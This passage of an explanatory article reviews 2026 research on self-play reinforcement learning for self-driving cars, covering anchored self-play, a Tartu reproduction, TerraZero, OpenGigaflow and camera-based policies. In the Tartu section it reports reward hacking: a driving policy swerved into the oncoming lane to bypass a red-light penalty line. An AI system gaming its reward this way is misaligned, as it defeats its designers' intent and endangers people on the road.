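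Their method, from June 2026, scales up the 2024 remedy. They first train a behavioural-cloning policy on a small set of human driving, then freeze it and call it the anchor. Next they train a new policy from scratch by self-play, minimising

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))]

Here π_θ is the new policy, θ stands for its network weights, and τ is the frozen anchor. L_PPO is PPO's ordinary loss. The observation is o, and E is the average over the observations that the new policy itself encounters while driving. The weight λ, set to 0.075, determines how much the human data count. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

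D_KL(τ ‖ π_θ) = Σ τ(a|o) log[τ(a|o) / π_θ(a|o)]

with the sum taken over all actions a. Suppose that the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 in some situation and accelerates with probability 0.1. If the new policy does the same, the divergence is zero. If it brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.37, and if it brakes only 1 percent of the time, 3.8. The penalty is therefore heavy when the policy almost never does what the anchor usually does, and light for moderate differences. A policy can accept it where the ordinary reward for avoiding a crash is large enough.

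This freedom is essential because the anchor drives badly. With 30 minutes of data, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 percent of replay scenes, while the self-play policy that used it did so in 97 percent.

The ordinary reward was again minimal, with 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The human data came only from Waymo's expert drivers, who drove the recording cars. For comparison, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested SMART, an imitation model trained on the full dataset, which they count as 52 days of driving. The table gives results in human replay as percentages of 10,000 unseen scenes.

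| Policy and human driving data | Any collision | At-fault collision | Off-road | Goal reached without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play, none | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Anchored self-play, 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Anchored self-play, 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| SMART, 30 minutes | 17.9 | 12.5 | 16.8 | 37.9 |
| SMART, 52 days | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the tested car and the tested car was moving toward it. A tested car that is hit from behind is therefore not at fault, even if it had just cut in. SMART comes from the Waymo challenge, where models receive no destination, so the last column probably favours self-play.

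The anchor also made collisions less severe. The measure of severity is the change in a car's velocity on impact, which depends on the closing speed and the two vehicles' masses. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when this change exceeds 15 miles per hour, which corresponds to a closing speed of about 27 miles per hour between cars of equal mass. Under pure self-play, 23.3 percent of at-fault collisions (about 50 of 213) exceeded the 15-mile-per-hour threshold, compared with 2.0 percent (about one of 62) for the anchored policy. The second figure is imprecise because it represents so few crashes, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

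Much of the improvement probably comes from slower driving. Pure self-play agents took 38 steps on average to finish their trips, while anchored agents took 64. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, arriving 26 steps earlier makes the goal worth 30 percent more, and the minimal reward has no penalty for speeding. The anchored agents also kept larger gaps and yielded more often at junctions.

### Results that cut the other way

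The last column of the table shows almost no difference between pure self-play and self-play with 30 minutes of human data. The anchor prevented collisions, but off-road events more than doubled, from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Some of these may not be bad driving, since 1.2 percent of the cars also left the road when the researchers replayed the human drivers' own actions in the simulator, rounded to the nearest available action. An anchor trained on such actions would pull the policy toward the same errors. Collisions that were not the policy's fault also rose, from 0.6 to 1.3 percent, perhaps because a slower car spends more time in front of replayed drivers who cannot brake for it.

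The anchored policy also remains less humanlike than the imitation model. Its realism score in the Waymo challenge was 0.725, compared with 0.680 for pure self-play and 0.755 for SMART, and adding more human data did not raise the anchored policy's score. (Gigaflow's earlier score of 0.62 is not comparable because the challenge's scoring has since changed.) SMART was no safer in the main test despite its higher realism score, which suggests that driving like a human and avoiding collisions are partly separate abilities.

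On the 200 scenes where the recorded paths crossed most often, the best anchored policies had at-fault collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of runs. The paper says that these policies kept their margin over SMART, but SMART's rate was 2.7 percent, so the advantage had disappeared on this measure. Pure self-play did worse, at 4.9 percent. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and could brake, anchoring helped less. The at-fault collision rate was then 3.8 percent for pure self-play, 2.8 percent with an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data and 3.6 percent with one trained on three hours.

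Perhaps the most awkward result for self-play is that agents trained directly against replayed human traffic had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3 percent in replay, less than half that of the anchored self-play policies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already found the same pattern in 2024. Their replay-trained agents with the human penalty collided in 11.4 percent of unseen replay scenes, compared with 14.7 percent for their self-play counterparts.

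Such agents trained under the same conditions as this test, in which nobody else reacts. When the 2026 agents drove among copies of themselves, they had at-fault collision rates of 0.8 to 1.2 percent, worse than anchored self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues reasonably conclude that training with partners that react and change helps make a policy robust. But the result also means that a low collision rate in replay is not enough to show that self-play is the better way to prepare for human traffic.

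### How much human data remains necessary

The extreme version of Vinitsky's claim was that self-play could produce human-level driving without human-level data. The 2026 experiment supports a more moderate version, in which self-play teaches a policy to control the car and avoid collisions, and a small amount of human driving data moves it toward human conventions. The experiment used thirty minutes of human data, 2,500 times less than the 52 days used to train the imitation model. Needing any human data is a larger concession in principle, because no amount of additional self-play can reveal which convention people use, as the game with two drivers shows.

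The 30 minutes also exclude the roads, starting positions and destinations that self-play took from as many as 50,000 Waymo scenes. With the same 30-minute anchor but only ten scenes, the at-fault rate was 14 percent instead of 0.7 percent. A company would therefore still need maps and realistic traffic situations from many places, although these are cheaper to collect than good driving demonstrations.

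Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues showed that human data can serve some of the same purposes as hand-written reward terms, with much less effort from the designer. Their experiment does not prove that every self-play policy needs human data. Its pure self-play agents had a three-part reward that encouraged them to rush, whereas Gigaflow's designers used no demonstrations but penalised harsh manoeuvres and driving against traffic. The experiment did not compare an anchor with a reward of that kind.

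The hand-written terms keep one advantage, since a designer can state a rule and adjust its weight directly. An anchor passes on the habits in the recordings, including bad ones, but only where the network can observe what those habits depend on. The 2026 policy's inputs don't include traffic lights, so no amount of human driving data could have directly taught it to stop at a red one.

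## Reproductions, camera input and the step to real roads, 2026

These experiments left out more than traffic lights. The Gigaflow team acknowledged in 2025 that all its work was in simulation and largely ignored perception. Vinitsky told Interconnects that putting such a policy straight onto the road might be possible, but he mainly recommended it as a base to build on. A manufacturer with a good perception system but no full self-driving team could train a policy in two or three days, try it in traffic with a safety driver, and use the experience to improve it and check its safety. Vinitsky had already worked on reinforcement learning in real cars, but those cars had an easier task. They stayed in their lanes on a highway and smoothed out stop-and-go waves.

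A policy can lose performance on the road for several reasons. The car's steering, brakes and tyres respond differently from the simulator's formulas. Its sensors miss hidden objects and misjudge speeds, whereas the simulator supplies exact values. The reward may omit traffic rules or express them badly. People on the road also behave differently from the copies of itself that the policy trained with. Human driving data can help with human behaviour and some of the rules, but not with tyres or cameras.

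### A policy for Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu published an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach for a car they eventually want to deploy in Tartu. They modified PufferDrive, the open-source simulator from Vinitsky's laboratory, and trained agents on a detailed map of the city that includes 436 km of lanes. In each episode, 32 agents start within a 200-metre-wide square of the map, among parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. As in Gigaflow, each agent has its own random reward weights.

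They trained two networks, a Transformer and a simpler Deep Sets network, for 8 to 10 days each on one GPU. Each had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's network. The Deep Sets network ran much faster, so it collected 11 times as much experience in about the same time.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving in training | 630 years | 57 years | about 9,500 years |
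| CARLA score, official testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA score, LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA score, Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax collision rate | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.43% |

The CARLA scores make the Transformer look more dangerous than it was. CARLA multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. On the official routes, the Transformer completed 84 percent of the route on average, but its infraction factor was only 0.41, largely because it ran red lights and stop signs. Across the three CARLA tests, it collided with vehicles 15 times and with a pedestrian once, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. In Waymax, however, it collided five times as often as Gigaflow.

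Some of the red-light violations were reward hacking, in which the policy avoids a penalty without doing what the designers wanted. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and an agent receives a penalty for crossing it. The line does not reach across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swing into that lane, pass beside the line and enter the junction on red. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 violations the researchers reviewed. In the other 84 percent, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction, but the training reward did not penalise it.

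The stop-sign failures have a simpler cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the researchers set no penalty for driving past either. Of the 117 violations they reviewed in CARLA, 62 percent happened when the car had nobody to wait for. In 24 percent, the car stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14 percent it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

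Vehicle dynamics caused a different problem. In the Tartu simulator, the policy sets the steering angle and acceleration directly, while a CARLA vehicle responds in a more complicated way. Early policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. The researchers solved this by multiplying every steering and acceleration command in training by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which were hidden from the policy. A command for 10 degrees of steering could then produce anything from 9 to 11. Since the policy cannot rely on one exact command for each bend, it has to respond to where the car goes, which also works in a car with unfamiliar steering. Gigaflow varied its vehicles too, but its policy could observe the differences.

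The researchers also hid the tyres' friction coefficient, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.3, from the policy. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, a car starts to slide wide at about 42 km/h at the lowest value and 57 km/h at the highest, so slowing down makes sense for a policy that does not receive the coefficient as input. These results are encouraging for real cars, whose responses also differ from any formula, although CARLA's physics is still a simulation.

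### Does the shortfall count against self-play?

The reward left a gap beside the red light and did not cover stop signs. The policies had never driven on CARLA's roads and had far less experience than Gigaflow's. However, the results do not show that more training would be enough. Deep Sets collided more often than the Transformer despite having 11 times its experience, and larger networks made little difference in preliminary tests. Sisask and colleagues also do not know why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, since its simulator seems to have modelled them in much the same way.

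Other failures are harder to separate from self-play. The researchers staged 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on the main road and a car approaching from behind a give-way line, with the same policy driving both. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of encounters. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies of the policy had found a workable way to take turns that ignored the lines, much like the drivers in the two-driver game who all agree to keep to the wrong side.

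In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked, and then neither cleared the road. Two copies of the policy might have resolved this together, and Sisask and colleagues list overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons for the low scores. At crossings, the policy stopped for 39 percent of waiting pedestrians. When a pedestrian was already walking, it usually drove over the crossing behind them, but in 15 percent of cases it drove in front of them.

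A designer could penalise some of this behaviour, such as being in the junction while the light is red, but other penalties are hard to define. The researchers have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded, and suggest using human driving data instead.

### Unfamiliar situations and TerraZero

Driving among copies of itself is a poor test of how a policy copes with other kinds of behaviour. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, including Vinitsky, introduced BehaviorBenchmark, a standard set of closed-loop tests of how learned driving policies behave and generalise. They also used InterPlan, which alters recorded nuPlan scenes to include construction sites, accidents, jaywalkers and dense traffic. On InterPlan, their PPO policy scored 42.1 out of 100, almost the same as PDM-Closed, a hand-designed planner that scored 42. A combination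 of PPO and PDM scored 43.2. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not guarantee good driving in rare situations.

In July 2026, *TerraZero*, a paper from Applied Intuition, reported a score of 70.87 on the same InterPlan scenes, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, which was hand-designed. TerraZero takes roads from real maps and fills them with random traffic. Besides copies of the policy, it adds cautious and assertive scripted drivers, pedestrians who cross outside crossings, groups of crashed cars and lanes closed by cones. The scripted road users keep the policy from depending entirely on its copies. They also make training resemble the test, as the developers acknowledge, so the InterPlan score is better evidence for the value of practising such situations than for an ability to handle entirely new ones.

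The same policy, with about 3.5 million parameters, scored 94.19 on nuPlan's Val14 test with reactive traffic, where Gigaflow had scored 93.8. This small lead is weak evidence of a better method because TerraZero trained on nuPlan's maps and Gigaflow did not. For avoiding at-fault collisions, TerraZero scored 99.02 on Val14 and 95.5 on a larger, 335-scene version of InterPlan, which has more difficult scenes. It therefore caused a collision in at least 0.98 percent of the Val14 scenes and 4.5 percent of the InterPlan scenes.

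A separate experiment suggests that policies gain little from training on maps of the place where they are tested. The team trained five policies on different sources and tested each on Waymo scenes and on four nuPlan cities. Average realism ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731, and average safety from 0.722 to 0.740. The policy with the lowest averages had trained on just five synthetic CARLA towns, and it scored close to the others, which weakens the team's criticism of Gigaflow's synthetic maps. A policy trained only in American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, although it had never practised driving on the left. One whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The policies seem to follow the direction of the lanes on the map instead of memorising a side of the road. Each of these scores comes from only about 100 scenes.

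### OpenGigaflow

Outside researchers could not easily build on Gigaflow or TerraZero because neither team had released a system with the same performance. Sisask and colleagues, for example, found conflicting statements about the stop-line reward in the Gigaflow paper and had to guess. In December 2026, Charraut and colleagues released OpenGigaflow, a simulator with training code and trained agents. The car-parts supplier Valeo, the research group KE:SAI and Vinitsky's laboratory spent a year developing it.

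OpenGigaflow matches the benchmark performance of Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero. Its agents trained only on synthetic traffic in CARLA's maps and did not train on the planning benchmarks. Earlier open-source projects, including GPUDrive, PufferDrive and the work by Distelzweig and colleagues, lacked the necessary scale and several important features. The Tartu results are therefore better evidence about one version of the recipe than about what self-play can achieve.

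The new system also makes the experiment easier to repeat, because it reproduces the original training recipe on one GPU instead of eight. With eight current GPUs, it runs at 10.5 million steps per second, compared with 2.8 million for TerraZero on eight GPUs and 1.2 million for Gigaflow in 2025. It would take about 26 hours to run a trillion steps, whereas Gigaflow's run took almost ten days. The hardware differs, so not all of the gain comes from better software.

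### From object lists to camera images

All these policies receive exact lists of nearby objects. In a real car, a perception system could produce such a list, but with errors and gaps. An end-to-end policy instead plans a path directly from camera images. Rowe and colleagues, including Vinitsky, trained one in June 2026 with a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws the view from each car using simple shapes rather than realistic images. Vehicles and pedestrians are plain boxes, lane markings are thin strips and traffic lights are small spheres. The simple shapes let Gigapixel run at about 50,000 steps per second on one GPU.

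Reinforcement learning on images was still too expensive for a large network, so the training has three stages:

1. A small "teacher" policy learns from object lists by self-play, using a version of Gigaflow's method, for 25 billion steps.
2. A larger "student" policy drives all the vehicles using only the drawn images. At each situation it reaches, the simulator starts a parallel copy of the world in which the teacher drives on from there. The student learns to plan the path that the teacher took.
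3. The researchers pair real camera images with Gigapixel drawings of the same moments. They freeze the planning part of the student and retrain its visual part until a real image produces nearly the same internal signals and planned path as the drawing.

The second stage adapts DAgger, the remedy for covariate shift that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In DAgger, an expert shows the right action in situations the learner gets into. Here, copies of the learner also drive the other cars. In a test with a smaller network, this method took roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same driving score.

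The group evaluated the policies on two benchmarks. HUGSIM reconstructs recorded streets as realistic images and lets the policy drive through them. NAVSIM-v2 tests a planned path for a few seconds without letting the policy replan, first from the car's recorded position and then from positions shifted away from it. The table compares different training for the same two network designs. One plans a single path, and the other proposes 64 and chooses among them.

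| Design and training | HUGSIM | NAVSIM-v2, overall | Recorded positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path, imitation | 20.7 | 25.5 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| One path, self-play | 33.2 | 29.5 | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| 64 paths, imitation | 35.7 | 48.3 | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| 64 paths, imitation with extra simulated data | 38.1 | 54.7 | 84.2 | 64.6 |
| 64 paths, self-play | 38.5 | 50.1 | 77.8 | 63.5 |

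The last two columns support the argument about covariate shift. Both imitation policies did better than their self-play counterparts from positions where a human had been, and worse from shifted ones. But imitation with additional simulated data, which included examples of recovery, did better than self-play from both kinds of position. Self-play is therefore one way to teach recovery, but it was not the best on this benchmark.

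Self-play had the highest overall score on HUGSIM, but by only 0.4 points over the strongest imitation policy. On the most difficult scenes it did much worse than ordinary imitation, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitation policy drove fast and often escaped cars that were trying to hit it, while the self-play policy yielded and got stuck. The imitation policy's collisions happened at an average speed of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play policy, so the more cautious self-play policy may be preferable despite its lower score on those scenes.

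Another comparison separates the benefit of self-play from that of practice in general. With the single-path design, behavioural cloning in Gigapixel gave a HUGSIM score of 18.6. Ordinary DAgger, in which the student controls one car, raised it to 30.1, and having copies of the student drive the other cars raised it further, to 33.2. Most of the improvement came from letting the student encounter the results of its own driving. The third training stage was just as important, since the score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 without the requirement to match internal signals.

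These policies had no human paths to imitate, but their training scenes came from 335,000 nuPlan recordings of 20 seconds each. Pedestrians and cyclists in those scenes repeated their recorded movements. The simplified images also leave out debris, weather and unusual obstacles.

Another problem is that the teacher has information the student cannot see. If the teacher brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van, the student has to learn to brake for no visible reason. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by removing the teacher. Its simulator draws similarly simple images at up to 500,000 steps per second on one GPU, fast enough to train a policy on them directly with PPO. After 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km, this policy drove nearly as well as one trained on object lists, and better on road layouts from Waymo recordings. It also learned to slow down where something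 blocked its view. But Yin and colleagues tested it only on drawn images and left adapting it to real ones for later.

*DriveZero*, from September 2026, still uses a teacher, which Wang describes as learning with PPO in interactive versions of recorded scenes. A camera-only policy then learns from the teacher's paths. Without imitating human paths, this policy achieved state-of-the-art results on HUGSIM and both versions of NAVSIM. Several groups have thus shown that driving skills learned in a very simple simulator can still work with realistic or recorded images.

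### Evidence from the road

None of these papers reports a road test of a policy trained by self-play. Rowe and colleagues write that earlier self-play work showed "promising transfer to real-world driving", but Gigaflow's transfer was to simulations based on recorded scenes. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for real traffic and plan to add hidden objects and sensor errors to their training. The TerraZero team leaves tests on physical vehicles to future work and regards tyre friction and suspension as unsolved parts of the gap between simulation and reality. KE:SAI, one of the groups behind OpenGigaflow, writes in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) that it will use its research vehicle for real-world testing, including tests of sensor noise and calibration problems.

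A short demonstration would reveal problems with steering, sensors and traffic rules, but it could not show that the policy crashes less often than people do. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy beats Vinitsky's estimate of the human crash rate would take about 60,000 to 300,000 miles of driving without a crash. With a safety driver on board, the testers would also have to judge which interventions had prevented crashes.
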